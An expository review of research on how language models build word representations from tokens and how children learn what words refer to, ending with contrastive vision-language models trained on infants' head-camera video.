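Engineers fix a model's list of tokens before training. The list contains strings of characters, with no meanings or grammatical properties, and it lacks many words. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 2 models splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

During training, the model learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A word that is a single token therefore has something like an entry in a lexicon. "Northeastern" is split into several tokens, so if the model represents it as a word, it must assemble that representation from the pieces.

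Most research on this process uses Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. For every token in a text, the model keeps 4,096 numbers, which 32 layers update in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information only from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the numbers for one token at a time. The numbers for "astern", the last token of "northeastern", are therefore the first that could represent the whole word.

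### Whole words inside the model

In *From Tokens to Words*, Guy Kaplan and colleagues looked for such representations. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made non-words by shuffling the tokens, leaving endings such as "ing" in place. They gave a simple classifier the model's internal representation of the last token of each string. Its accuracy at telling words from non-words was close to chance in the first layers but reached 89% by layer 13. With the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%, so the difference between words and non-words mostly appears once the word is complete.

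The researchers next tested whether the last token's numbers identify the particular word. They artificially split single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the numbers for "ts" were closer to the embedding of "cats" than to that of any other token. They did the same with misspelled words. Words that normally take several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with, so the researchers instead inserted the last token's numbers into a request to repeat a word twice and checked whether the model wrote out the original word.

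| Words | Success at the best layers | Success at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, artificially split | Over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Single-token words, misspelled | About 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Words that normally take several tokens | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the remaining 22.6% of multi-token words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon". The model may instead represent some of them in a form it can't use when researchers insert that representation as input.

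Another experiment tested the model's knowledge about a word, since repeating a word requires only its spelling. When the researchers split a country's name in two, the model named the country's capital 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 41% when they deleted the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole name, which occurred in about 5% of layers. Deleting the same number of random outputs reduced it only to 74%. Assembling the whole name therefore seems to help the model retrieve what it has learned about the country.

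Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found another sign that language models assemble words from tokens. They trained classifiers to identify a token and its neighbors from the model's internal activations. The classifiers could still do this for most tokens through the early layers. But at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", they quickly stopped being able to identify that token and the ones before it, as if the model had replaced the separate tokens with a single representation of the word or name.

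They turned this effect into a score for finding a model's vocabulary. For each token in a sequence, they measure how far the classifiers' probability for each of the two tokens before it falls between layers 1 and 9. They add the fall if the earlier token is inside the sequence and subtract it if not. They also add the fall in the probability of the last token itself, measured at that token, then divide the total by the number of falls. For example, if the probabilities measured at the last token of "tw" + "ists" fall by 0.8 for "ists" and 0.7 for "tw", and the three falls for tokens outside the word are 0.1 each, the score is (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.24.

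The method was poor at listing a model's vocabulary. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. It found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, though others were phrases such as "thank you for your understanding". The model may store such phrases as units, as a toddler may store "all gone", but Feucht and colleagues point out that there is no correct list to check against. Because their classifiers were linear, they may have missed information about the pieces that had changed form rather than disappeared.

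### Retrieving a word or computing it

Kaplan and colleagues think the feed-forward layers store words and retrieve them once attention has gathered the pieces. Busigin and Pinter tested this more closely in 2026 by splitting single-token words and comparing their representations near the end of the network with those of the intact words. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, "po" + "or" scored 0.91 against "poor", but "err" + "or" scored only 0.48 against "error".

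The researchers then copied the output of one component from the successful word into the failed one. When they copied the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero), the model's representation moved 53% of the way toward "poor". For pairs that shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the feed-forward output also closed 53% of the gap. Attention apparently carries information about the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward part combines the two. The same two steps appeared in twelve models, though some needed up to ten layers to complete them.

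When Busigin and Pinter gradually strengthened the feed-forward output from zero to its normal level, the match with the whole word improved smoothly. They conclude that the model computes the word continuously instead of looking up an entry. A similar question divides dictionary accounts from the discriminative lexicon. The experiment is not decisive, because a system that blends many stored items could also respond smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues describe their inner lexicon as "soft", with each word made from several stored components. Busigin and Pinter also left out words that always take several tokens, which are the ones a model most needs to assemble.

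### Counting words or counting occurrences

A lexicon should also make it possible to treat each word as one item, however often it occurs. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested this with invented adjectives such as "pepulative", which could become "pepulativeness" or "pepulativity". Among real adjectives ending in "-lative", 88 have a noun in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness". But some of the "-ness" nouns are much more frequent. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and "manipulativity" 26 times. GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", as did a simple analogy program that counted every occurrence. The same program chose "-ity" when it counted each word once.

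Earlier research suggests that people count each word once. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers about 50 invented adjectives ending in "-ive" and 50 ending in "-ous". When the program counted each word once, it agreed with the majority on 76% of the "-ive" adjectives and 64% of the "-ous" ones. When it counted every occurrence, it agreed on 70% and 52%. These differences of three and six adjectives are weak evidence. GPT-J agreed with the majority on 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 on 44% and 40%.

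A comparison of 2,835 rare English words gives firmer evidence. People found words with recognizable parts, like "precancellation", more familiar than other rare words, while GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that these models lack a mental lexicon in the human sense. However, a model's probability for a word estimates how often the word occurs, not how familiar it seems. Asking the model to rate familiarity might have given a different result.

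### What invented words seem to mean

People have intuitions about the meanings of invented words, based on parts that resemble real ones. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Jing Chen and colleagues compared these intuitions with the answers of five large models. In the first of two Italian experiments, 60 people saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer in meaning. In the second, another 60 people matched an invented word to one of two real ones. Each experiment had 50 items.

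The researchers also tested fastText, an older program that represents a word by all its overlapping letter sequences, much as the discriminative lexicon does. In the first experiment, fastText matched 66.3% of people's individual choices. The large models matched between 48.5% and 58.8%, and of these only Minerva, which was trained mainly on Italian and English, did reliably better than chance. In the second experiment, four of the five large models did better than chance under at least one set of instructions. GPT-4o did best with 59.7%, compared with 58.1% for fastText.

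Tokens may explain the difference. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the invented "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", an Italian ending meaning "small". It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a useful clue. In English, it splits off the "gl" in "glitter", which other words for shining share, but it splits "glisten" into "g" and "listen".

The test favors fastText, because researchers used it to choose which options counted as related. People also disagreed with one another. Their average uncertainty of 0.87 bits corresponds to a split of about 71% to 29%, so a model that always chose the more popular answer would agree with individuals only about 70% of the time. Since no model could do better than that, 66.3% is an excellent score and 58.8% is a respectable one.

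The evidence that large models ignore the parts of words is also limited. In the second experiment, the estimated effect of fastText's similarity cue was 0.27 for fastText, 0.35 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.22 for o4-mini and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. The last two effects were not statistically significant, but 50 items are too few to show that they are smaller than the others. The models' answers were also unstable. Over three repetitions, o4-mini gave the same answer every time on only 16% to 32% of items, while guessing would produce 25%.

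### Ratings of early words

For familiar words, researchers can compare a model's judgments with people's more directly. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) asked two versions of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3.1 to rate 695 words from the CDI checklist on 21 features. The models rated every word ten times, following nearly the same instructions that earlier studies had given to adults.

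All four models ranked the words much as people did on concreteness, on how easily a word evokes an image, and on how easily a body can interact with the thing it names, with correlations above 0.82. Correlations were below 0.45 for arousal, the intensity of emotion a word provokes. Agreement was also poor on iconicity, the resemblance between a word's sound and its meaning, which people judged after saying the word aloud.

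The models' ratings differed most from human ratings for function words, such as prepositions and conjunctions. People consider "in" and "more" more concrete than "of" and "because", but the models rated them all as abstract.

Hagihara and Miyazawa also compared the ratings with the age at which children learn each word. Children tend to learn words associated with babies earlier. The correlation between age and rating was −0.29 for the human ratings and −0.52 for GPT-4o's. The researchers suggest that the model may exaggerate the relationship, or that the human ratings may be noisier.

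The results show that a model can report many facts about common words that people learn partly through their bodies. But the human ratings came from adults, so they don't describe a two-year-old's lexicon. Many of the ratings were also published before the models were trained, so the models may have learned some of them directly.

### Links between words

To study how a model's words are connected, Xiao and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to respond to each of 12,281 cues with the first words that came to mind. They ran more than a million trials with each model to match a large human dataset. Networks built from GPT-4o's answers predicted people's judgments of how similar words are in meaning about as well as networks built from human answers.

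The models' answers were much less varied than people's. Their entropy was about 2.9 bits lower, equivalent to choosing from about one-seventh as many equally likely words. Some of this difference is expected because the human answers came from thousands of people with different lexicons, while each set of model answers came from a single network. The researchers gave the models an age, sex and education for each trial, but this did not reproduce the variety of a real population.

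These answers are evidence of links in meaning, but they don't show that one word makes the next easier to process, as priming does in people. The researchers didn't test whether similar words compete. Given "bea", a model assigns some probability to the endings of both "beaker" and "beach", which resembles a listener's set of candidates, but the researchers didn't compare how the candidates gain and lose strength in models and in listeners. They also didn't examine whether models substitute similar words by mistake, as speakers do.

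The studies also used fully trained models, so they can't show whether a model's representations of words gain detail and connections during training as a child's do. Hagihara and Miyazawa point out that researchers could study this with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released thousands of copies saved during training.

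## How children work out what a word refers to

An infant who recognizes the sound of "rabbit" still has to find out what the word means. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine explained why this is difficult by imagining a linguist visiting people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The obvious guess is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "animal", "ears", "running" or "dinner". Pointing doesn't show which meaning is right, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its fur.

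Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, compare infants to the stranger in Quine's example, who hears an unfamiliar word and cannot tell which of many possible things it refers to. Psychologists have suggested that children solve this problem by making assumptions about what names usually mean, working out what the speaker has in mind, comparing the situations in which they hear a word, or guessing and checking the guess later. A child could do all of these, so most experiments try to isolate one.

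### Assumptions about names

In the 1980s Ellen Markman and other psychologists proposed that children never consider most of Quine's possibilities. Under the whole-object assumption, a child assumes a new name refers to a whole object, not to its parts, color or material. George Hollich, Roberta Golinkoff and Kathy Hirsh-Pasek tested this in 2007 with objects that infants could have seen as two things. Twelve-month-olds linked a new name to the whole object, even when the experimenters drew attention to one part.

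The child must then decide what else the name covers. Young children often group things that go together, such as soup and a spoon. When Markman and Jean Hutchinson showed two- and three-year-olds a dog, a different kind of dog and some dog food, the children tended to match the first dog with the food. When the experimenter called the first dog by an unfamiliar name and asked for another one, the children chose the second dog more often. They apparently assumed that a name covers things of the same kind. This tendency may start very early. *Meaning as mentalization* cites experiments in which three-month-olds formed a category from a set of objects when they heard the same invented word with each one, but not when they heard a tone.

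Mutual exclusivity is the assumption that each thing has only one name. A child who knows "truck" and sees a truck beside an unfamiliar gadget will usually hand over the gadget when someone asks for "the blicket". The same assumption can help children learn words for parts. In 1988 Markman and Gwyn Wachtel showed three-year-olds a picture, said a new word and asked whether it meant the whole object or a part, outlining each with a finger. The children chose the part in 20% of trials when the object was unfamiliar and in 57% when they already knew a name for it.

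Children also rely heavily on shape, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones named an unusually shaped object and asked young children and adults which other objects had the same name. Both groups mostly chose objects of the same shape, even if the size or material was different.

Much of this evidence comes from children of 18 months or older, who already know many words, so it can't show that children had these assumptions before they learned words. Some experiments suggest that the assumptions come from experience. In 2002 Linda Smith and colleagues taught a small group of 17-month-olds the names of categories whose members all had the same shape. After seven weekly sessions, the children extended other new names by shape, which untrained children of that age did not do, and they also learned more object names outside the laboratory.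 In 2009 Krista Byers-Heinlein and Janet Werker found that infants of 17 and 18 months who were learning one language looked at the unfamiliar object when they heard a new word. Infants learning two languages did so less, and those learning three did not show this tendency. Children who regularly hear two or three names for the same thing have less reason to expect each thing to have only one name.

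Children's assumptions about what words mean may also be side effects of something simpler. Aslin and Wang (2021), in *A distributional perspective on the gavagai problem in early word learning*, attribute the whole-object assumption to the speed at which parents name things, which leaves infants little time to take in details. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a model that only strengthens links between words and objects, yet behaves as if it followed mutual exclusivity, because it gives more attention to words and objects whose partners are still uncertain. Similarly, Rico, a border collie who knew the names of more than 200 things, could fetch an unfamiliar object when he heard an unfamiliar name.

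The shape bias is the most disputed of the four. Andrei Cimpian and Markman found that children relied on shape less when an experiment gave them other ways to sort the objects. Linda Smith and Larissa Samuelson replied that the experiment used categories the children already had words for, so it did not show how they learn new ones.

### Judging what the speaker means

Michael Tomasello, Paul Bloom and others think that children learn words mainly by understanding people. If a child can tell what her father is talking about, she can ignore almost everything else in the room.

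In the early 1990s, Dare Baldwin tested whether infants use a speaker's gaze to work out what a new word refers to. She waited until an infant was absorbed in one toy, then looked at a different toy and said a new name. Infants who linked the name to whatever they were looking at would attach it to the wrong toy. Infants of 18 and 19 months looked up, followed Baldwin's gaze and later chose the toy she had been looking at.

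Gaze is only one clue to what someone means. In 1994, Tomasello and Michelle Barton had an adult say she would find "the toma" and then search several hiding places. She took out one or two objects, scowled and put them back, then smiled at another and stopped looking. Two-year-olds learned that the last object was the toma, although it was not the first thing they saw after hearing the word. In 1998, Bloom and Lori Markson asked three- and four-year-olds to draw a balloon and a lollipop. The two drawings usually looked alike, but the children later named each one as what they had meant to draw.

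These results are hard to explain if children only link sounds with sights, but such links may still form alongside social understanding. In *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, Bannard and Tomasello (2012) taught words to 24-month-olds either during an interaction or without social contact. When asked to point to the right object, the children succeeded only with words taught during the interaction. In a looking test, they looked at the right object in both cases. Bannard and Tomasello suggest that the two tests measure different kinds of learning. If so, an infant who looks at the right picture may have learned an association that she cannot yet use to answer someone.

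Social understanding also doesn't fully answer Quine. An infant who follows a speaker's gaze can find the rabbit, but can't tell from gaze alone whether the speaker means the rabbit, its ears or its color. Timing is another problem, because Bergelson and Swingley's infants, who recognized common nouns, were about a year younger than the infants who succeeded in Baldwin's study. Infants much younger than Baldwin's can follow gaze in simpler situations, so social cues may help them learn their first words, but this probably doesn't involve anything as sophisticated as understanding a failed search.

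### Comparing situations

Quine's linguist hears "gavagai" once, but children hear words many times, as *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* observes. In cross-situational learning, a child works out what a word refers to by tracking what is present across many uses of it.

Suppose an infant sees three slides, each with two colored shapes, and hears two words with each slide. Nothing indicates which word goes with which shape.

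| Slide | Words | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bosa, manu | red, blue |
| 2 | bosa, kaki | red, green |
| 3 | manu, kaki | blue, green |

No slide is informative by itself, but the totals are. The next table gives the number of times each word occurred with each shape.

| Word | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| bosa | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| manu | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| kaki | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A learner who picks the most frequent shape for each word gets all three right.

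Smith and Yu tried a larger version with 55 infants aged 12 and 14 months, using six invented words and six brightly colored shapes. Over 30 slides of four seconds each, every word occurred ten times with its own shape and, on average, twice with each of the others. Training took less than four minutes. In each test trial, the infant saw two of the shapes and heard one of the words four times.

Infants in both age groups looked significantly longer at the right shape, and 46 of the 55 infants looked longer at it on average. When Smith and Yu analyzed the six words separately, each age group showed reliable learning of four. In related experiments, adults learned more pairs from a set of 18 than from a set of nine. A larger set can be easier because any two words occur together less often, so misleading pairings are less likely to be repeated.

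The task in the infant experiment was much easier than learning words in ordinary life. The words were spoken in isolation, the infants had only two things to look at, and every word's referent was on the screen. Bunce and Scott (2016) made the task harder by showing 2.5-year-olds four new objects at a time. The children found the referent when each of the other objects appeared only once. When another object appeared with the word on three of the four trials, their success depended on which trial that object was missing from.

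*What have we learned from 15 years of research* (Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023) reports that many groups, including older adults and children with autism, have since succeeded at such tasks. One study of an isolated community in Papua New Guinea found no learning, possibly because the participants had no experience of laboratory tests. Performance also varies greatly from person to person, and few studies have checked whether learners remember the words later. Much remained to be shown about infants, as the title of a review by Smith, Suanda and Yu suggests: *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning*.

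### One guess at a time

Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) argue in *Propose but verify* that a learner makes one guess about what a word refers to and remembers only that guess, so learners in these experiments may not be counting. If the guessed object is there the next time the learner hears the word, she keeps the guess. Otherwise, she picks something else from the new scene.

This procedure also leads to the right answer eventually, because only the true referent is always present. A final test therefore can't distinguish it from counting, and Smith and Yu acknowledge that their test did not. The two procedures differ in what a learner does just after a wrong guess. Suppose someone guesses on slide 1 that "bosa" means the blue shape, and slide 2 shows red and green. A learner who has kept counts will choose red, which was also on slide 1, while one who remembers only the blue guess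 has to choose at random and will be right half the time.

Trueswell and colleagues looked for this difference in adults, who heard 12 invented words five times each. Each time, they clicked on the picture they thought the word referred to, and nobody told them whether they were right. The first experiment had 15 participants and always showed five pictures. The second, with 29, showed only two pictures on one occasion for most words, so that after a wrong guess there was only one alternative to remember. The third, with 63, often showed two pictures several times in a row. The table shows how accurate people were when their previous guess for the same word was right and when it was wrong.

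| Experiment | Pictures on the trial analyzed | Expected from guessing | After a wrong guess | After a right guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% | About 20% | Just under 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | About 20% | Just under 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | Near 50% | 78%, rising to about 93% |

After a wrong guess, people behaved as if they had never seen the right object with that word. Their eye movements in the first two experiments gave no sign that they remembered the pairing either. In a control experiment, 47 people made no choices until the fourth time they heard each word and did about as well, so clicking probably didn't make people commit to one guess.

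However, a larger experiment found that people remember some of the alternatives. Yurovsky and Frank (2015), in *An integrative account of constraints on cross-situational learning*, tested 1,196 adults online. When a word came up for the second time, the program showed either the object the person had chosen before or one they had passed over, with only new objects around it. Someone who remembered only their guess would choose the passed-over object no more often than chance. People did better than chance in every condition, even with eight objects on the screen and several other words in between, but they remembered their own guesses much better. Results differed in a second experiment that paired the passed-over object with a new word, so people were not simply choosing whatever looked familiar.

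Differences in experimental design may explain much of the disagreement. Trueswell and colleagues reused the same 12 categories throughout, so a bear that was the right answer for one word kept appearing as a wrong answer for others, and eleven other words came between two uses of the same word. In Yurovsky and Frank's experiments, the wrong answers were always new, which made a weak memory easier to detect. Their model, in which learners favor one candidate but keep weaker traces of others, fits their data better than pure counting or pure guessing.

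People can keep a wrong link between a word and an object even after they learn the right one. In *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning*, Roembke and McMurray (2025) first paired each word with two objects, then trained adults with feedback until they almost always chose the right one. If the word had often been paired with the wrong object early on, their eyes were still drawn to that object when they heard the word. This would not happen if learners discarded each failed guess.

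Most of this evidence comes from adults, and children may learn differently. In *Four‐ and six‐year‐old children track a single meaning*, Wang, Luo and Li found that children kept only one meaning when the referent was clear. Roembke and colleagues describe another study in which four-year-olds learned best when their first pairings were correct, while young adults learned best after starting with some incorrect ones. Roembke and colleagues favor a mixed account, in which links build up gradually while attention and deliberate guesses influence which links form.

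Forgetting the alternatives might not slow a learner much. Oudeyer and colleagues describe simulations of how many words a learner would need to hear each day to learn 60,000 words in 18 years. A learner who remembered every candidate meaning and eliminated the wrong ones needed to hear about 142 words a day, and one who only guessed and tested needed 214. But the simulated learners never heard a word when its referent was absent, which often happens to children.

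### Combining intention with co-occurrence

A learner who only counts has no reason to prefer "ball" over "the" as the name of a ball, since both words are common when a ball is around. In 2009 Michael Frank, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum built a model that adds a simple idea about speakers, which is that they first decide what to talk about and then choose words for it. It is a Bayesian model, like the segmentation models described earlier, and it compares whole lexicons, which here are lists of word–object pairs:

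P(*L* | data) ∝ P(*L*) × ∏ Σ P(words | *I*, *L*) P(*I* | objects)

*L* is a possible lexicon, and P(*L*) is higher when the lexicon is shorter. *I* is what the speaker intends to talk about, which could be one, several or none of the objects in view. The learner can't observe the intention, so the model adds up (Σ) the probabilities of all the possible intentions in each situation, then multiplies (∏) the results across situations. Some words, such as "the" and "look", may refer to nothing, and the model can leave them out of the lexicon.

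Mutual exclusivity follows from these principles. Suppose a child has heard "ball" ten times when someone was talking about a ball, and now hears "dax" while looking at a ball and a gadget. If "dax" also meant "ball", the speaker would have had two names to choose from each time. The model assumes that speakers choose equally among an object's names, so the probability of hearing "ball" all ten times would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If "dax" names the gadget, the ball has only one name, and the speaker would use it every time. The model therefore favors the gadget without a special rule that forbids second names.

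Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum tested the model on transcripts of mothers playing with their infants and lists of the objects in view. It learned a small lexicon in which most word-object pairs were correct, while simpler models that relied on co-occurrence alone produced many more wrong pairs. But like many such models, it received speech and scenes already divided into words and objects. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian models of this kind choose among possibilities specified in advance. Those possibilities did not include "rabbit ears", so the model did not have to solve Quine's problem.

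The basic model also infers intentions without information about where anyone looks. A different model by Chen Yu and Dana Ballard, which *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* discusses, learned words better when it used social cues as well as co-occurrence.

### Choosing a referent and remembering it

Children sometimes seem to learn a word from a single use. In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had an adult ask three- and four-year-olds for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". The tray the adult wanted was olive green and the only other tray was blue, so the children could find the right one without knowing the word. Days later, many still remembered something about "chromium", although some knew only that it was a color. Carey and Bartlett called the quick first step fast mapping and distinguished it from the much slower process of learning the full meaning.

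Later studies found that some fast-mapped words last. In 1997 Lori Markson and Paul Bloom reported that children remembered a new word a month after hearing it. The children remembered a new fact about an object equally well, which suggests that fast mapping relies on general memory rather than an ability specific to words.

Choosing the right object once doesn't ensure that a child will remember its name. When a child hears "blicket" and sees a truck and an unfamiliar gadget, she can choose the gadget because she knows the truck is called something else, without remembering anything about the gadget or the sound of its name. In 2008 Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson found that 24-month-olds were very good at such choices, but five minutes later they picked out the same objects by name no more often than chance. They did remember names if the experimenter had also held up the object and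 named it.

In *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, Spiegel and Halberda (2011) tested separately whether 72 two-year-olds could work out which object a new word referred to and whether they remembered it. The children had only a few seconds to work out each word, but they could still point to the right object at the end of the session. Whether children remember a word depends on the details of the test. Vlach and Sandhofer (2012) showed that earlier experiments had included memory aids, such as repeating the word, and that without them people forgot many of the words over time.

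### Why verbs and abstract words are harder

Jane Gillette, Henry Gleitman, Lila Gleitman and Anne Lederer introduced the human simulation paradigm in 1999 to find out how much a scene reveals about a word. In this method, adults guess words from silent videos of parents talking to children. In their study, a beep marked when the parent said the mystery word, and participants saw six clips for each word. They eventually identified about 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. The participants already had adult concepts, so the difficulty must lie in what the scenes show.

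In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) measured how often a scene helps an observer identify a word. They used 288 clips, each 40 seconds long, of parents talking to infants aged 12 to 15 months. Adults had to guess words drawn from the 24 most common nouns and 24 most common verbs in the recordings. At least half of the adults guessed correctly in only 7% of the clips, and fewer than a third did in 90%. The most informative clips were all for nouns that name whole objects, such as "bag", "ball" and "horse". Preschoolers who took a shorter version also did better with the clips that adults found informative (53% correct) than with the others (22%).

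*The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* gives three reasons why watching is a poor way to learn verbs. People often use a verb when the event isn't happening, as in "let's go to the park". Verbs such as "think" and "want" describe states of mind, which nobody can see. And some pairs of verbs describe the same event from different participants' points of view, so whenever a dog chases a cat, the cat also flees the dog. Seeing more chases doesn't help a child tell "chase" from "flee", because both words fit every such scene. Abstract nouns such as "idea" are also hard to learn by watching, because they have no visible referent.

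Children may get past this by using the grammar of the sentences in which they hear a verb. *Seeking Meaning* notes that learners in laboratory experiments can also work out some verbs and adjectives by comparing situations. But the experimenters choose which events to show and make sure the right one is included.

Medina and colleagues also used the clips to study how people combine information from several situations. New participants saw five clips for each of 12 nouns, and for three of the four groups one of the five was highly informative. When the informative clip came first, 66% of guesses were correct on that clip and 41% on the fifth. People who saw the informative clip third or last did significantly worse, and those who saw only uninformative clips did not improve. Someone who kept accurate counts would end with the same answer whatever the order of the clips.

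This supports the idea of single guesses, although forgetting could also make the order matter. Oudeyer and colleagues report that counting models can also produce order effects if what a learner already knows influences what she attends to next. In *Easy Words*, Gleitman and Trueswell (2018) argue that accumulating observations would hinder a learner who had to remember them all. In a real room, each new scene adds dozens of objects that might be relevant, and most of them are misleading.

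### What infants see when they hear a name

Adults watching the silent videos see the parent and child from across the room. A toddler is much closer to the toys, and her short arms bring whatever she is holding near her face, so a scene that looks cluttered to an adult may look simple to her.

Researchers can check this by putting small cameras on children's heads. Oudeyer and colleagues cite recordings of free play in which a single object often filled most of the infant's view. Usually the child or a parent was handling it, and parents are likely to be talking about such an object. In 2012 Chen Yu and Linda Smith found that toddlers later remembered an object's name better if the object had been large and central in their view when the parent said it. The following year, Daniel Yurovsky, Smith and Yu gave adults a version of the silent-video task and found that the adults learned object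 names better from video shot by the child's head camera than from video shot across the room.

Adults can misjudge what a child sees. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes how Yu recorded his own children with head cameras and found that they often couldn't see the things he was pointing at. Yu's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin now looks like an apartment, with nearly 30 cameras in the walls and ceiling. Parents and children both wear eye trackers, so the researchers know where each is looking when a parent names something.

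In a recent study from the same laboratory, parents read a picture book to their toddlers. The children's own pointing did more than their parents' pointing to focus attention and narrow down what a word could mean, and the children learned words more efficiently when they led. Some of this advantage may arise because children usually point at what already interests them. Other work from the laboratory suggests that a child can share attention without looking at faces. Many children with autism look at faces less than other children, but they still attend to the same things as their parents by following their parents' hands.

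Head-camera recordings suggest that Quine's problem is less severe for the names of objects that children handle, which are also the words that adults can guess from silent videos. The recordings help less to explain how children learn words like "think" or "idea", and they don't show how a child knows that a word means the whole toy and not its color. Because the recordings capture roughly what a child sees and hears, researchers have also used them to train neural networks.

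## Models that learn the names of things from children's video

Several groups have trained neural networks on head-camera video and transcripts of what people said, to test whether cross-situational learning would work in a real home. Unlike most earlier models of this kind of learning, these networks don't receive a list of the objects in view.

### Contrastive training

These networks are contrastive vision-language models. A program takes each utterance in the transcript and pairs it with a frame, a still image from about the same moment in the video. Training then repeats four steps:

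1. An image encoder, which is a neural network, turns each frame into a list of several hundred numbers.
2. The program looks up a list of numbers for each word in the utterance and averages the lists. In the simplest models, word order makes no difference.
3. It compares every frame in a small batch with every utterance in the batch. The similarity is highest when the two lists have the same proportions.
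4. It adjusts the model so that each frame becomes more similar to its own utterance and less similar to the others.

Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between frame *i* and utterance *j* in a batch of *N* pairs. The probability that the model gives to the true utterance for frame *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ)

and the loss is the average surprisal of the true utterances:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

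The temperature τ is a small number, often 0.07, that magnifies the differences between similarities. The program also calculates the loss for choosing a frame for each utterance, and averages the two losses.

Suppose a batch contains a frame of a ball with "look at the ball" and a frame of a shoe with "where's your shoe". Each frame has a similarity of 0.5 with its own utterance and 0.4 with the other, and τ is 0.1. The probability of the true utterance is *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + *e*⁴), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 with natural logarithms. If training changes the similarities to 0.6 and 0.3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

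If the ball is lying on a rug, the same adjustment also makes "ball" more similar to rugs. But the rug is often in view when people talk about other things, and those pairs make "ball" less similar to it. Over many pairs, "ball" should end up most similar to whatever is usually in view when people say "ball" and usually missing when they don't. People say "look" about almost everything, so it doesn't end up especially similar to any one thing.

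### One child's video

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model of this type on 61 hours of video from one boy's head camera. The recordings cover about 1% of his waking hours between the ages of 6 and 25 months and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances. The researchers first trained the image encoder on the boy's video without any words, so nothing in the model came from the internet.

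In the test, the model received a word and four images and chose the image most similar to the word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. One version of the test used frames from the boy's videos, showing 22 kinds of things and places, such as cars, cribs and stairs. The other used photographs of 64 kinds of objects on white backgrounds, which looked very different from the training video.

| Model | Boy's own scenes | New photographs |
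|---|---|---|
| Trained on the boy's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with utterances and frames shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled model was trained on the same words and frames but learned almost nothing, so the real model must have learned from which words and sights occurred together. The real model's closeness to CLIP on the boy's own scenes is less impressive than it looks, because ambiguous categories lowered CLIP's score too. Categories such as "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous in home video because many frames of other things also contain them.

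On the new photographs, the model did about as well as someone who knew 13% of the words and guessed the rest. Some of the words were very rare in the boy's recordings. "Pizza" and "crib" had three training examples each, compared with 481 for "ball".

The model linked the word "hand" to sand as well as to hands, because people in the recordings mostly said "hand" while the boy was playing with sand. A child who could follow a speaker's gaze, or compare what he saw with his own hands, would probably not make this mistake for long.

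The model also read typed words, so it did not have to segment speech or recognize the same word in different voices. But typed words leave out the intonation and emphasis that parents use to draw attention to a word.

### Three children

The boy was one of three children in the SAYCam collection of recordings. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, used software to transcribe all 500 hours and trained separate models on each child's video. The best models scored 51%, 49% and 43% on 41 kinds of things in new scenes from the same child's life. On photographs with white backgrounds, models scored about 36% when trained on the original boy's video, and 30% and 28% when trained on the other children's.

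Using about 3.5 times as much of the boy's speech raised the score on the original 22 categories only from 56.9% to 63.2%. Replacing the averaged word lists with a more powerful network that accounts for word order made no consistent difference.

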